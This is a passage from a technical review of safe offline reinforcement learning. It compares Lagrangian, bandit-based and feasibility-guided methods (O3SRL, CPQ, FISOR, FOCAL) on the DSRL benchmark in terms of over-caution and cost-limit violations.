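Any reward-only offline algorithm can then learn from the relabeled data. O3SRL restricts the multiplier to a few fixed values, such as 0, 1.25, 2.5, 3.75 and 5, and chooses among them with EXP3. EXP3 is a bandit algorithm, meaning a rule for choosing repeatedly among options when only the result of the chosen one becomes known. It maintains a probability $P(\lambda)$ for each multiplier and, after trying one, multiplies its probability by

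$$\exp\big(-\eta\,\tilde V/P(\lambda)\big),$$

where $\tilde V$ is the estimated total of the relabeled reward and $\eta$ is a step size. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Dividing by $P(\lambda)$ compensates for multipliers that it rarely tries.

EXP3 makes multipliers that give a low total relabeled reward more likely, so the penalty tends to rise when the policy's cost is over the limit and fall when it is under. Suppose the policy earns 0.6 per step at a cost of 0.4, with a limit of 0.3 per step. The relabeled reward is 0.6 with $\lambda=0$ and 0.1 with $\lambda=5$, so EXP3 shifts toward 5. If the cost falls to 0.2, the relabeled rewards are 0.6 and 1.1, and EXP3 shifts toward 0.

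This design doesn't need the separate procedure that CBPL and PDCA use to estimate each policy's cost, but it still depends on estimates. The theorem assumes that the offline algorithm supplies an unbiased $\tilde V$, which must also come from fixed data. If $\tilde V$ reflects underestimated costs, the bandit will choose too low a penalty.

Let $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$, let $K$ be the number of multipliers and let $T$ be the number of rounds. The proof shows that O3SRL's average policy and multiplier are within

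$$\epsilon_{\text{offline}}(n) + H\sqrt{\frac{2K\log K}{T}} + \frac{H}{K}$$

of an equilibrium of the game. The first term is the error of the underlying offline algorithm, so all the coverage assumptions are hidden inside it. The last term is the price of using a grid. With $\gamma=0.99$ and five multipliers, it is 20 in a problem where the largest possible reward is 100.

That drawback is probably an artifact of the proof. The payoff is linear in $\lambda$, so competing with the two extreme multipliers is equivalent to competing with every multiplier between them, and PDCA's multiplier player uses only those two. The ablation is consistent with this explanation. On six tasks, O3SRL averaged a reward of 0.52 with two multipliers and 0.55 with either five or ten, and it stayed well within the cost limit every time.

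The cap on the multiplier matters far more. The paper argues that any positive cap gives an equivalent problem, which the proof sketched above contradicts. In the gait example, the correct multiplier is 50, and under a cap of 40 the agent would always choose the fast gait at twice the permitted cost. The paper's own tests show the same thing. These are the results on four tasks in which a robot must circle inside a safe zone, with normalized cost in brackets and a safe maximum of 1:

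| Robot | Cap of 2 | Cap of 5 | Cap of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 0.79 (13.32) | 0.49 (0.23) | 0.37 (0.00) |
| Car | 0.75 (8.07) | 0.66 (0.11) | 0.57 (0.00) |
| Ball | 0.82 (7.20) | 0.62 (0.06) | 0.58 (0.01) |
| Ant | 0.58 (0.25) | 0.48 (0.00) | 0.41 (0.04) |

A cap of 2 works very badly for three robots but is best for the ant, where the standard cap of 5 lowers the reward by at least 0.10. In theory, raising the cap beyond what is necessary should slow learning without changing the final mixture, but in practice it lowers the reward. One likely reason is that the theorem does not cover the tested version, which updates the policy only ten times per round and returns the last policy instead of the mixture. Someone with only a fixed dataset could not run this comparison to find the right cap.

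With a cap of 5 and a strict cost limit of 5 per run, O3SRL was the only one of nine methods to stay safe on all eight tasks in the main comparison, but it was over-cautious on some of them. On the task where a drone must fly fast, it earned a reward of 0.32 at a normalized cost of 0.68, while CDT, a method based on a sequence model, earned 0.58 at a cost of 0.07. When the researchers raised the limit to 40, O3SRL still earned only 0.38.

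Choosing among multipliers does work better than fixing one. On the circling-drone task with a cost limit of 40, five fixed multipliers were tested, and the best one that stayed within the limit earned a reward of 0.52. The next lower multiplier earned 0.82, but its cost was almost twice the limit. O3SRL, which chooses among multipliers, earned 0.65 with a cost at 85% of the limit.

PDOCRL has a stronger theorem. Ko and colleagues' neural-network version was also safe on all eight tasks, but its average reward of 0.30 was the lowest of the eight methods they compared. On the circling ant task its reward was zero, while O3SRL earned 0.48 at zero cost. Both used the same benchmark data, so PDOCRL was over-cautious by at least 0.48 on that task. A proof that over-caution vanishes with enough data evidently doesn't help much in predicting how much remains with neural networks and a dataset of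 ordinary size.

### Improving on the behavior policy

Wei, Peng and colleagues (2024) aim for a more modest guarantee in *Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, WSAC, is meant to obtain at least as much reward as a reference policy while being no less safe, up to an error that shrinks with more data. The reference can be the behavior policy.

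Adversarial training here means training the critics toward the worst case the data allow. Among value functions that roughly satisfy the Bellman equation on the data, it favors a reward critic that makes the learned policy look bad compared with the reference and a cost critic that makes the learned policy's cost look high. A policy identical to the reference has an advantage of zero under every such function, so the learned policy can safely fall back on the reference. It departs from the reference only where there is a benefit even under an unfavorable critic. PDCA's critics contain a similar comparison with the recorded actions.

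Ko and colleagues list WSAC among the methods that work under partial coverage. They note that it needs access to the reference policy or the data distribution, and that its exact form requires solving a min–max problem that is intractable in general.

The guarantee's usefulness depends on the reference policy. In the gait example, the recorded mixture earns 2,000 at a cost of 40, so a policy that is no less safe than the mixture may still exceed the limit of 30. If the gentle controller is the reference, the learned policy is safe, but its guaranteed reward is only 1,000. Choosing between the two gaits at random could earn 1,500 within the limit, so a policy can improve on the behavior policy and still be considerably over-cautious.

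### Which sense of "sub-optimal" the theorems exclude

The theorems show that learning a safe policy from fixed data does not in itself force a loss of reward relative to the best safe policy that the data cover. Like the combined method, PDCA has a reward critic, a cost critic and a Lagrange multiplier, but it sets no fixed limit on divergence from the data. Its error vanishes as the dataset grows, if the assumptions hold. A tight KL limit, by contrast, reduces reward even with unlimited data and perfect critics, as in the three-action example. The sub-optimality therefore comes from a tight divergence limit that never loosens, not from cost critics or multipliers as such. CPQ's error bound does not establish whether CPQ is near-optimal, because the proof assumes that the filter accepts the best safe policy.

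The game-based proofs hold even if training is unstable and the multipliers swing between their extremes, because their guarantee is for the average of all the policies. The guarantee doesn't apply to an algorithm that keeps only its last policy.

No theorem guarantees learning the best safe policy in the real environment if the data don't cover it. A weaker goal is to match the best safe policy that the data do cover, which is the standard for judging over-caution. Ko and colleagues prove such a result for reward alone. A cost limit makes the proof harder, because the proof uses the optimality of $\pi^*$ to bound how much reward a violation can gain. Compared with a weaker policy, a small violation might gain a great deal. PDCA can handle this case by raising the multiplier cap to $1/((1-\gamma)\epsilon)$, provided that the data still cover every candidate policy well enough to estimate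 its cost. The required data then grow as $1/\epsilon^4$, so halving the error takes sixteen times as many recorded steps instead of four times as many.

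## How much over-caution, and how much violation, do benchmarks show?

On the field's standard benchmark, the combined methods break the cost limit much more often than they give up reward. In the fullest published comparison, BCQ-Lagrangian exceeded the limit on 30 of 38 tasks and BEAR-Lagrangian on 24. CPQ, which Xu and colleagues designed to be less conservative, was the most over-cautious of the older methods. But the scores depend heavily on tuning. In a 2026 comparison on the same datasets, BCQ-Lagrangian was over-cautious on eight tasks where it had previously been unsafe.

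### The tasks and the scores

The benchmark is DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), which Liu and colleagues built from 38 tasks in three simulators, with just over 75,000 recorded trajectories:

| Simulator | Tasks | Trajectories | What the agent does | What has a cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | 21 | 51,709 | Steers a small robot to goals, buttons or boxes, follows a circle, or runs | Hazards, leaving a safe zone, speeding |
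| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 8 | 14,498 | Runs or circles as a ball, car, drone or ant | Leaving a safe zone, speeding |
| MetaDrive | 9 | 9,000 | Drives a car through traffic | Collisions, leaving the road, speeding |

Liu and colleagues recorded the robot data by training several safe reinforcement learning algorithms through live interaction while gradually raising or lowering the cost limit, so the recorded behavior ranges from timid to reckless. For the driving data, they varied the aggressiveness of a rule-based driver. They then removed some trajectories wherever many had similar total reward and cost. This keeps the data varied, but the share of unsafe behavior reflects the researchers' choices and may differ a lot from the share in ordinary records.

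The benchmark scores a policy $\pi$ by its average total reward $R_\pi$ and total cost $C_\pi$ per run, without discounting:

$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R_\pi - r_{\min}}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}, \qquad C_{\text{norm}} = \frac{C_\pi}{l}.$$

Here $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest total rewards recorded for the task, and $l$ is the cost limit. A policy's normalized reward is below 0 if it earns less than $r_{\min}$ and above 1 if it earns more than $r_{\max}$. A normalized cost of 1 is exactly the limit, so a total cost of 30 under a limit of 20 gives a normalized cost of 1.5.

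Liu and colleagues test each method at three cost limits, which are 20, 40 and 80 in Safety-Gymnasium and 10, 20 and 40 in the other two simulators. They use three random seeds per limit and 20 test runs per seed, so each published score is an average over 180 runs.

### The first results

A 2023 preprint by Liu and colleagues gives averages for 23 representative tasks. BCQ-Lagrangian's average cost exceeded the limit in all three simulators, at 2.88 in Safety-Gymnasium, 3.70 in Bullet-Safety-Gym and 1.01 in driving. BEAR-Lagrangian exceeded the limit in both robot simulators, with costs of 2.06 and 2.91. In driving its cost was 0.30, but its reward was 0.01, about the same as that of the worst recorded drive. CPQ was over-cautious in driving, with a reward of −0.06 at a cost of 0.05, but its cost reached 9.66 on a navigation task in which a car has to press buttons.

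The 2024 journal version by Liu and colleagues covers all 38 tasks. The three driving tasks behind BCQ-Lagrangian's average of 1.01 have the same scores as before (0.47, 1.02 and 1.53), but the other six raise the average to 2.05. In the table of full averages below, cloning means plain imitation, and each entry gives the reward with the cost in brackets:

| Method | Safety-Gymnasium | Bullet-Safety-Gym | MetaDrive |
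|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning all data | 0.46 (3.03) | 0.64 (3.36) | 0.42 (2.06) |
| Cloning safe data | 0.34 (0.75) | 0.52 (0.82) | 0.18 (0.58) |
| BCQ-Lagrangian | 0.50 (3.29) | 0.74 (3.11) | 0.54 (2.05) |
| BEAR-Lagrangian | 0.39 (2.70) | 0.48 (3.80) | 0.02 (0.39) |
| CPQ | 0.27 (2.79) | 0.33 (1.12) | −0.06 (0.06) |
| COptiDICE | 0.37 (2.65) | 0.55 (2.55) | 0.58 (2.77) |

BCQ-Lagrangian incurred almost the same costs as cloning all the data, which ignores cost. It earned somewhat more reward than cloning, so its reward critic evidently helped, but its cost critic and multiplier made little difference on average. This fits Xu and colleagues' argument that unsafe data pull a policy over the cost limit, but not their conclusion that the combined method is too conservative. Liu and colleagues offer another explanation, that the cost critics misjudge how safe the learned policy is. These averages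 cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

### Cloning safe data as a yardstick

A reward score alone cannot show over-caution. The top of the scale is set by the highest-reward trajectory in the dataset, regardless of its cost, so a score of 0.5 may be poor on one task and the best possible within the cost limit on another. Nobody knows the best safe reward for these tasks, so measuring over-caution requires a proxy for it.

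One candidate is the best recorded trajectory that stayed within the limit, which Hu and colleagues use when they prepare their training data. But a single trajectory may score well by luck. In some Safety-Gymnasium tasks, the robot occasionally starts with a hazard-free path to the goal, and no policy can guarantee such a start.

A policy cloned from the safe trajectories is a better yardstick, because its score is an average over many test runs. If it stays within the limit, the data clearly support its level of reward. Any other method that earns less is over-cautious by at least the difference. Applying this test to each task in the journal version gives the following counts:

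| Method | Over the limit | Safe, but earned less than cloning | Safe, and earned at least as much | Safe, but cloning was unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ-Lagrangian | 30 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| BEAR-Lagrangian | 24 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| CPQ | 18 | 13 | 5 | 2 |
| COptiDICE | 30 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

Whenever BCQ-Lagrangian was safe, it earned at least as much as cloning, so these results don't show that it is over-cautious. BEAR-Lagrangian was over-cautious on seven tasks, six of them in driving. CPQ's 13 shortfalls were all larger than 0.1, and some were very large. On the half-cheetah, for example, it earned 0.29, while cloning earned 0.88 at a lower cost.

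The worst shortfalls look more like failed training than caution. CPQ earned less than the worst recorded drive on all nine driving tasks. On Safety-Gymnasium's running ant, CPQ and BEAR-Lagrangian both scored −1.01, which is below the worst recording by more than the whole range of recorded rewards. A policy that stayed close to the data would be unlikely to do this badly. CPQ's inflated cost estimates may have made its filter reject every action. These results still count as over-caution, since the data support a much better safe policy, but loosening a divergence penalty might not fix them.

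A method can also exceed the cost limit and get less reward than safe cloning on the same task. On the drone-circling task, CPQ had a reward of −0.22 at a cost of 1.28, while safe cloning had a reward of 0.56 at a cost of 0.57. The table counts such results only as violations.

Cloning is an imperfect baseline for measuring over-caution. It exceeded the limit on seven of the 38 tasks, probably because small imitation errors led the policy into unsafe states. An engineer could try to avoid this by cloning only trajectories whose cost is below, say, half the limit. Cloning also isn't designed to stitch good segments together, so the true over-caution may be larger than the measured shortfall. Small differences in score are weak evidence because scores vary widely between runs. On medium-difficulty roads with sparse traffic, for example, cloning's reward was 0.33 with a standard deviation of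 0.34.

### A stricter cost limit

In 2024, Zheng and colleagues tested 26 of the tasks with lower limits, to imitate applications where safety is critical. They allowed a total cost of 10 per run in Safety-Gymnasium and 5 in the other simulators:

| Method | Safety-Gymnasium | Bullet-Safety-Gym | MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning all data | 0.35 (6.05) | 0.72 (10.58) | 0.40 (3.21) |
| BCQ-Lagrangian | 0.38 (11.38) | 0.71 (10.63) | 0.59 (7.48) |
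| CPQ | 0.02 (10.58) | 0.32 (5.28) | −0.06 (0.24) |
| COptiDICE | 0.29 (5.94) | 0.55 (7.64) | 0.63 (10.26) |

BCQ-Lagrangian exceeded the strict limit on all 26 tasks, and COptiDICE exceeded it on 24. CPQ stayed within it on 13, but its highest reward on any of those was 0.08. None of these methods offered a usable compromise between safety and reward.

The costs are much higher than in the original tests, but a lower limit raises the normalized cost even if the policy stays the same. For example, a policy with a total cost of 53 per run has an average normalized cost of about 3.1 under limits of 10, 20 and 40, but 10.6 under a limit of 5. BCQ-Lagrangian's average in Bullet-Safety-Gym rose from 3.11 in the original tests to 10.63 under the limit of 5, so its behavior seems to have changed little on average despite the stricter limit. The change varied widely by task, with its normalized cost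 falling from 5.11 to 3.30 on the running ant and rising from 2.87 to 19.13 on the circling ant.

Zheng and colleagues also varied the limit in three simulated environments. Most methods that limit average cost were very sensitive to its value, and lowering it sometimes raised the final cost. That should never happen if the cost estimates are accurate and the multiplier works.

Some learned policies had higher costs than any trajectory in their datasets. CPQ's normalized cost of 40.06 on the button-pressing car corresponds to about 400 per run, and BCQ-Lagrangian's 57.06 on the half-cheetah to about 570. In each of these datasets, the highest total cost of any recorded trajectory is 250. Imitating the unsafe recordings could not have produced such costs, so the policies must have joined high-cost segments from different runs or taken actions that the data do not cover, and the cost critic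 did not prevent this.

### New runs in 2026

In September 2026, Hu and colleagues published results for all 38 tasks, each with a limit of 10. They write that they ran the older methods themselves, but the scores for BCQ-Lagrangian, CPQ and COptiDICE on 11 of the 21 Safety-Gymnasium tasks are identical to those in earlier papers. Four of these match averages from Liu and colleagues over limits of 20, 40 and 80, so they don't show performance at a limit of 10.

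The scores on the other two simulators are new. The last two columns below count tasks out of these 17, with the count from the 2024 journal version in brackets. "Over-cautious" means a method stayed safe but earned less than safe cloning.

| Method | Bullet-Safety-Gym reward (cost) | MetaDrive reward (cost) | Over the limit (2024) | Over-cautious (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning safe data | 0.58 (0.44) | 0.36 (0.13) | 0 (3) | – |
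| BCQ-Lagrangian | 0.60 (1.54) | 0.29 (0.64) | 4 (15) | 8 (0) |
| CPQ | 0.39 (0.29) | −0.05 (0.10) | 0 (4) | 13 (9) |
| COptiDICE | 0.48 (2.12) | 0.07 (0.93) | 6 (15) | 11 (1) |

BCQ-Lagrangian and COptiDICE went from mostly breaking the limit to mostly giving up reward. At least part of this change comes from how Hu and colleagues chose which results to report. If any configuration they tried for a method stayed within the limit, they reported the safe one with the highest reward. Otherwise, they reported the one with the lowest cost. This rule makes reported violations rarer and can reveal over-caution that the violations had hidden.

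Safe cloning's reward, the yardstick for over-caution, also differs between evaluations. In driving, it was 0.18 in the 2024 averages over limits of 10, 20 and 40, but 0.36 in a newer evaluation under a limit of 10. The best safe reward that the data allow cannot fall when the limit rises, because every policy that meets the lower limit also meets the higher one. If the newer score is accurate, cloning in 2024 earned at most half of what was available, and the earlier counts probably understate over-caution in driving. Measured against the newer score, CPQ's average shortfall in driving is 0.41 instead of 0.24.

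A November 2026 paper by Keswani and colleagues uses the same strict limits as Zheng and colleagues. It cites the benchmark's code library as the source of the older methods, but their average scores match Zheng and colleagues' exactly on all 24 tasks the papers share. Only the hopper and walker scores add new data to the comparison.

On the hopper, Keswani and colleagues report a reward of 0.81 for BCQ-Lagrangian at 14.96 times the cost limit. Hu and colleagues report a reward of 0.12 at 0.97 times the limit, while safe cloning earns 0.58 at 0.45 times the limit. Both papers used the same dataset and a limit of 10. BCQ-Lagrangian therefore far exceeded the limit in one paper and was over-cautious in the other, where it earned 0.46 less reward than safe cloning, so its over-caution was at least that large. CPQ's results differ almost as much, with a reward of 0.25 at 15.02 times the limit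 in the November paper and 0.57 at zero cost in the September paper.

With differences this large, a single set of scores is weak evidence about whether combining a cost critic with closeness to the data inherently makes a method over-cautious. The papers may have used different settings to control closeness, which would change the objective. But even with the same objective, differences in how the multiplier and critics trained could also have shifted the policy between over-caution and violation.

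### Less data, missing data and false labels

Liu and colleagues also trained the methods on different fractions of the trajectories. Costs fell with more data for most methods, most noticeably for BCQ-Lagrangian and CPQ. This suggests that inaccurate cost estimates caused some of their violations, because more data should make those estimates more accurate.

Keswani and colleagues tested two newer methods that classify states by whether the agent can still avoid a violation. They trained both on 25%, 50% and 100% of the trajectories for four tasks. Both methods stayed within the limit every time, but generally earned less reward with smaller datasets.

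Results also depend on which trajectories are missing. Liu and colleagues removed the low-cost, high-reward trajectories, so that high rewards appeared only with high costs. In Bullet-Safety-Gym, methods trained on this "tempting" data usually had high rewards and high costs. Removing the high-cost, high-reward trajectories instead tended to lower costs. The tempting data make the task harder because they contain fewer good safe examples and because a policy must give up more reward to stay within the cost limit.

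Keswani and colleagues trained their own method on only the 20% of trajectories with the lowest cost, and the results support the 2021 warning against simply deleting unsafe data. The method had zero cost on all three robots, but its reward fell from 0.83 to 0.27 on the hopper and from 0.81 to 0.46 on the running ant. Its reward on the half-cheetah barely changed. Some of the loss may come from having less data, which the experiment can't rule out because it had no control trained on a random fifth of the trajectories.

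In another test, Liu and colleagues mislabeled 1%, 5% or 10% of the high-cost trajectories as low-cost and high-reward. Real records could contain similar errors if, for example, a sensor missed a collision. Several methods did much worse, and in Safety-Gymnasium CPQ earned much less reward and had higher costs. A filter like CPQ's is vulnerable to such errors because a falsely low cost can let a dangerous action through, and the falsely high reward then leads the policy to favor that action.

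False labels can also make cloning the safe trajectories an unreliable baseline. Suppose 800 of 1,000 trajectories exceed the limit and 10% of those are mislabeled as safe. The set labeled safe then contains 200 safe trajectories and 80 unsafe ones, so 29% of the trajectories the cloned policy imitates are unsafe.

### What the scores hide

Averaging over cost limits can hide violations. A policy with a total cost of 17 per run scores 1.7 under a limit of 10, 0.85 under a limit of 20 and 0.43 under a limit of 40. Its average is 0.99, so it counts as safe even though it exceeds the strictest limit by 70%. Averaging over tasks can exaggerate violations, because one extreme result can dominate the average. Excluding the half-cheetah task lowers BCQ-Lagrangian's average cost in Safety-Gymnasium from 3.29 to about 2.5. Reporting results separately for each task and limit would make both problems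 easier to see.

The scores also depend on tuning that an offline user could not do. To measure the methods at their best, Liu and colleagues first adjusted each one in the simulator until it could solve the task without a cost limit. They then searched for the best safety settings, such as the size of the cost penalty, with a cost limit of 40, and finally tuned the settings specific to each method. Someone with only a dataset would have to choose these settings without test runs and would probably get worse results. Settings chosen for a limit of 40 may also work poorly at a limit of 10, which could explain some of the violations.

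All 38 tasks are simulations, and Liu and colleagues warn against designing methods that work only in these three simulators. Results can differ greatly even between two simulations of nearly the same task. On the circling car, CPQ's normalized cost was 0.33 in Bullet-Safety-Gym, but 2.29 and 2.69 on the two versions in Safety-Gymnasium, where the limits were twice as high. Liu and colleagues suggest that the difference may be due to run length, which is 500 steps in Safety-Gymnasium and 300 in Bullet-Safety-Gym. A real car drives for far longer than either, so small errors would have more time to carry it into situations the data do not cover.

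## Does separating recoverable from unrecoverable states reduce over-caution?

Separating recoverable from unrecoverable states reduces over-caution when the cost limit is zero. A state is feasible, or recoverable, if some policy starting there can avoid every future violation. FISOR, the feasibility-guided method of Zheng and colleagues, learns which states are feasible before it trains a policy. On eight robot tasks, it earned far more reward than a version that used an ordinary cost critic. FISOR is still over-cautious on many tasks, partly because of how it estimates feasibility and how it turns those estimates into a policy. It also doesn't account for any cost the owner is willing to allow.

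### Why a cost critic struggles with a limit of zero

A perfectly safe state has a future cost of zero, so any upward error in the critic's estimate makes it look unsafe. If the errors are normally distributed around zero, half of these states get an estimate above the limit.

A small tolerance reduces over-caution only a little. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, an agent must reach a goal while avoiding hazards. With a tolerance of 0.001, the cost critic still classified a large part of the safe area as infeasible. A large tolerance, however, can allow real violations. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a single violation with a cost of 1, 100 steps ahead, adds only 0.37 to the future cost, so a tolerance of 0.5 would allow it.

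### A value for the worst future violation

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a technique from control theory, replaces the total future cost with the worst future violation. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) calls it one of the most widely used approaches to hard constraints. It starts from a function $h(s)$ that is positive in states that violate the constraint and zero or negative elsewhere. The feasibility value is the worst violation on the way ahead under the safest policy:

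$$V_h^*(s) = \min_\pi \max_{t \ge 0} h(s_t), \qquad s_0 = s.$$

A state is feasible exactly when $V_h^*(s) \le 0$. For example, a car driving toward a wall at 10 meters per second that can brake at 5 meters per second squared needs 10 meters to stop. Its state is feasible at 12 meters from the wall but infeasible at 8 meters, because no action can then prevent the crash. The current cost at 8 meters is still zero because the car has not yet hit anything.

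The matching critic $Q_h(s,a)$ fixes the first action and assumes the safest behavior afterwards. Its Bellman update takes a maximum where a cost critic takes a sum:

$$Q_h(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \max\{h(s),\ V_h(s')\}.$$

The discount makes repeated updates converge, and the result approaches the true value as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

The benchmark data record costs but not $h$. Keswani and colleagues, following FISOR, set $h$ to $-1$ in states without a cost and to 25 in states with one. A safe state then has a value of $-1$, so a moderate error does not push it above zero. If a violation is unavoidable in $k$ steps, the update gives a value of $26\gamma^k - 1$. For a violation 100 steps ahead, this is about 8.5, which is easy to distinguish from $-1$. Beyond about 320 steps, the value falls below zero and the state wrongly counts as feasible.

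### Expectile regression

The update uses $V_h(s')$, the value of the safest action in the next state. Searching over all actions would select unfamiliar ones whose danger the critic underestimates. FISOR therefore uses a technique from implicit Q-learning, a reward-only method, that estimates the value of the best recorded action without evaluating unrecorded ones.

The technique is expectile regression. Ordinary regression on the recorded actions in a state gives their average value. Expectile regression weights errors on one side by $\tau$ and errors on the other by $1-\tau$. Suppose half the recorded actions in a state have a reward value of 10 and half have a value of 20. With $\tau = 0.5$ the result is the average, 15. With $\tau = 0.9$ it is 19, and with $\tau = 0.99$ it is 19.9. To find the safest action rather than the most rewarding one, FISOR reverses the weights:

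$$L(u) = |\tau - \mathbb{1}(u > 0)|\,u^2, \qquad u = Q_h(s,a) - V_h(s).$$

The result still depends on how often each action occurs in the data. Suppose the safe actions in a state have a value of $-1$ and the unsafe ones, which lead straight to a violation, have a value of about 24.7. With $\tau = 0.9$, which FISOR and Keswani and colleagues both use, the exact solution is below zero only if at least 73% of the recorded actions are safe. With $\tau = 0.99$, 20% is enough. In the earlier three-action example, 55% of the recorded actions are safe, so at $\tau = 0.9$ the state would count as infeasible although two of its three actions are harmless. A neural network also learns from neighboring states, so the threshold will be less sharp in practice.

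*V-OCBF* (2025) uses expectile regression to learn a related safety function and shows the same tendency. In its vehicle example, the learned feasible region grew as $\tau$ rose from 0.5 to 0.99.

*Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* measures the errors directly. In its test problem, a simulated car drives at constant speed and must steer around a circular obstacle. The state has only three variables, so the researchers could compute the true feasible region on a grid. FISOR rejected 5.5% of the feasible states and accepted none of the infeasible ones. The researchers link this to the discounted update, whose zero level does not exactly match the true boundary. But discounting cannot cause errors in this direction, because $h(s)$ is never larger than $\max\{h(s), V_h(s')\}$, so averaging the two can only lower the value and make a state look safer. The expectile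 is a more likely cause, especially because the recorded steering actions were random and many near the obstacle would have been unsafe.

MoViL has an explicit setting for the required share of safe actions. It starts with all states that are safe now and repeatedly removes those from which too few recorded actions lead to a remaining state. By default, it keeps a state if the estimated share of such actions is at least 10%. MoViL rejected 0.6% of the feasible states and accepted 0.4% of the infeasible ones. On a task in which a car drives in a circle, raising the required share above 10% lowered the reward and barely reduced the cost.

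### How FISOR turns feasibility into a policy

FISOR pursues reward only in feasible states, and only with actions that keep the agent in them. In infeasible states it ignores reward and reduces the violation as far as it can. Both objectives include a KL limit, which leads to a closed-form policy like the one for the combined method, $\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto \pi_\beta(a \mid s)\,w(s,a)$, with the weights

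$$w(s,a) = \begin{cases} \exp\big(\alpha_1 A_r(s,a)\big)\,\mathbb{1}\big(Q_h(s,a) \le 0\big) & \text{if } V_h(s) \le 0,\\ \exp\big(-\alpha_2 A_h(s,a)\big) & \text{if } V_h(s) > 0. \end{cases}$$

Here $A_r$ and $A_h$ are an action's advantages for reward and for violation. The constants $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ set how far the policy may depart from the data.

The indicator gives unsafe actions zero probability in feasible states, which the combined method's KL solution cannot do at any finite multiplier. There is also no multiplier to tune, and none of the critics depends on the policy, so errors in the policy cannot feed back into them. But the factor $\pi_\beta$ remains, so a rare good action still needs a large advantage to displace a common one.

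Misclassifying a state can cut the reward by more than half. If FISOR treats the state in the three-action example as infeasible, it avoids the costly action but ignores the rewards of the other two. The policy therefore takes those two in the ten-to-one ratio recorded in the data and earns 1.14, the same as cloning the safe data. If FISOR treats the state as feasible and $\alpha_1 = 3$, the policy takes the rare action 90% of the time and earns 2.35.

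To learn this policy, FISOR trains a diffusion model to reproduce the recorded actions and multiplies each action's training loss by its weight. When the robot runs, FISOR draws 16 candidate actions from the model and executes the one with the lowest $Q_h$. It does this even in feasible states where several candidates are safe, so this step favors safety over reward. Zheng and colleagues found that more candidates made the policy more conservative and that a larger $\tau$ made it more aggressive.

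### What the feasibility value adds

FISOR stayed safe on all 26 tasks that Zheng and colleagues tested, under strict limits of 10 and 5 per run. Its average reward was 0.30 in Safety-Gymnasium, 0.39 in Bullet-Safety-Gym and 0.36 in driving. No other safe method earned more on 20 of the tasks. On the other six, another safe method earned between 0.08 and 0.28 more from the same data, so FISOR was over-cautious there by at least that much.

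The most direct evidence on feasibility values comes from an ablation in which the researchers kept the rest of FISOR but identified the feasible region with a cost critic. Normalized costs are in brackets:

| Task | With a cost critic | FISOR |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, run | 0.30 (0.44) | 0.45 (0.03) |
| Ball, run | 0.08 (0.14) | 0.18 (0.00) |
| Car, run | −0.33 (0.00) | 0.73 (0.14) |
| Drone, run | −0.11 (5.12) | 0.30 (0.55) |
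| Ant, circle | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.20 (0.00) |
| Ball, circle | 0.02 (0.81) | 0.34 (0.00) |
| Car, circle | 0.01 (2.16) | 0.40 (0.11) |
| Drone, circle | −0.21 (0.26) | 0.48 (0.00) |

Compared with the cost critic, the feasibility value raised the reward on every task, and the average rose from −0.03 to 0.39. The cost critic evidently classified so many states as infeasible that the policy rarely pursued reward. Despite the extra caution, that policy still exceeded the cost limit on two tasks.

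Part of the gain may come from a more lenient threshold, not from replacing the sum with a maximum. When $h$ takes only the values $-1$ and 25, $(V_h+1)/26$ equals $\gamma^k$, where $k$ is the number of steps until the first violation. This is the discounted cost of the first violation, if a violation costs 1. The rule $V_h \le 0$ accepts a state if this discounted cost is at most $1/26$, or about 0.038. A cost critic that counted only the first violation would classify states identically with that tolerance, which is 38 times the one in Zheng and colleagues' illustration.

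Two other parts of FISOR matter mainly for safety. Removing the objective for infeasible states put the cost over the limit on five of six simulated-car tasks, because the policy never learned to recover. Replacing the diffusion model with a simple Gaussian policy also put the cost over the limit on five of the six.

### Following the critics' gradients

Keswani and colleagues keep FISOR's feasibility values but change how the policy uses them. Their method, FOCAL (November 2026), trains a conditional variational autoencoder, the kind of generative model that BCQ uses. For a recorded action $a$ and its reconstruction $\hat a$, the main part of the loss is

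$$\|a-\hat a\|^2 - \lambda_r Q_r(s,\hat a) \quad\text{in feasible states},\qquad \|a-\hat a\|^2 + \lambda_h Q_h(s,\hat a) \quad\text{in infeasible ones}.$$

In a feasible state, the best reconstruction is $\hat a = a + \tfrac{\lambda_r}{2}\nabla Q_r(s,\hat a)$, the recorded action shifted slightly in the direction that raises estimated reward. FOCAL can therefore improve on recorded actions, whereas FISOR can only make them more or less likely. FOCAL also excludes unsafe actions in feasible states from its training data.

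The argument for this change builds on the earlier point that exponential weights magnify the critics' errors. Suppose the error in an estimated advantage is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $\sigma$. Relative to the square of the correct weight, the variance of an exponential weight is then

$$e^{\alpha_1^2\sigma^2}\big(e^{\alpha_1^2\sigma^2}-1\big).$$

This is about 4.7 when $\alpha_1\sigma = 1$ and about 2,900 when $\alpha_1\sigma = 2$, so doubling the error multiplies the variance by more than 600. For FOCAL, Keswani and colleagues prove an upper bound on the update's variance that is proportional to $\sigma^2$, so doubling the error only quadruples the bound.

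The comparison has limits. The exponential result assumes uncapped weights, but FISOR's published code caps them. The bound for FOCAL also contains a potentially large factor for how strongly the model's actions respond to its parameters. FOCAL evaluates its critics at reconstructed actions, which may not be in the data, so it loses some of the protection that expectile regression provides. The reconstruction term limits this risk by keeping $\hat a$ close to $a$.

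An experiment on two tasks supports the argument. With the rest of FOCAL unchanged, exponential weighting with capped weights made the cost vary more during training and exceed the limit several times, while the gradient version stayed below it.

FOCAL also narrows its choice of actions near danger. It draws random codes $z$ and decodes them into actions. The standard deviation of the codes is $-V_h(s)$, limited to between 0.1 and 1. A state with $V_h = -0.4$ gets a standard deviation of 0.4, which keeps the actions closer to the most typical recorded ones. Of 16 candidates, FOCAL discards those with $Q_h > 0$ and executes the remaining one with the highest estimated reward. If none remains, it takes the candidate with the lowest $Q_h$.

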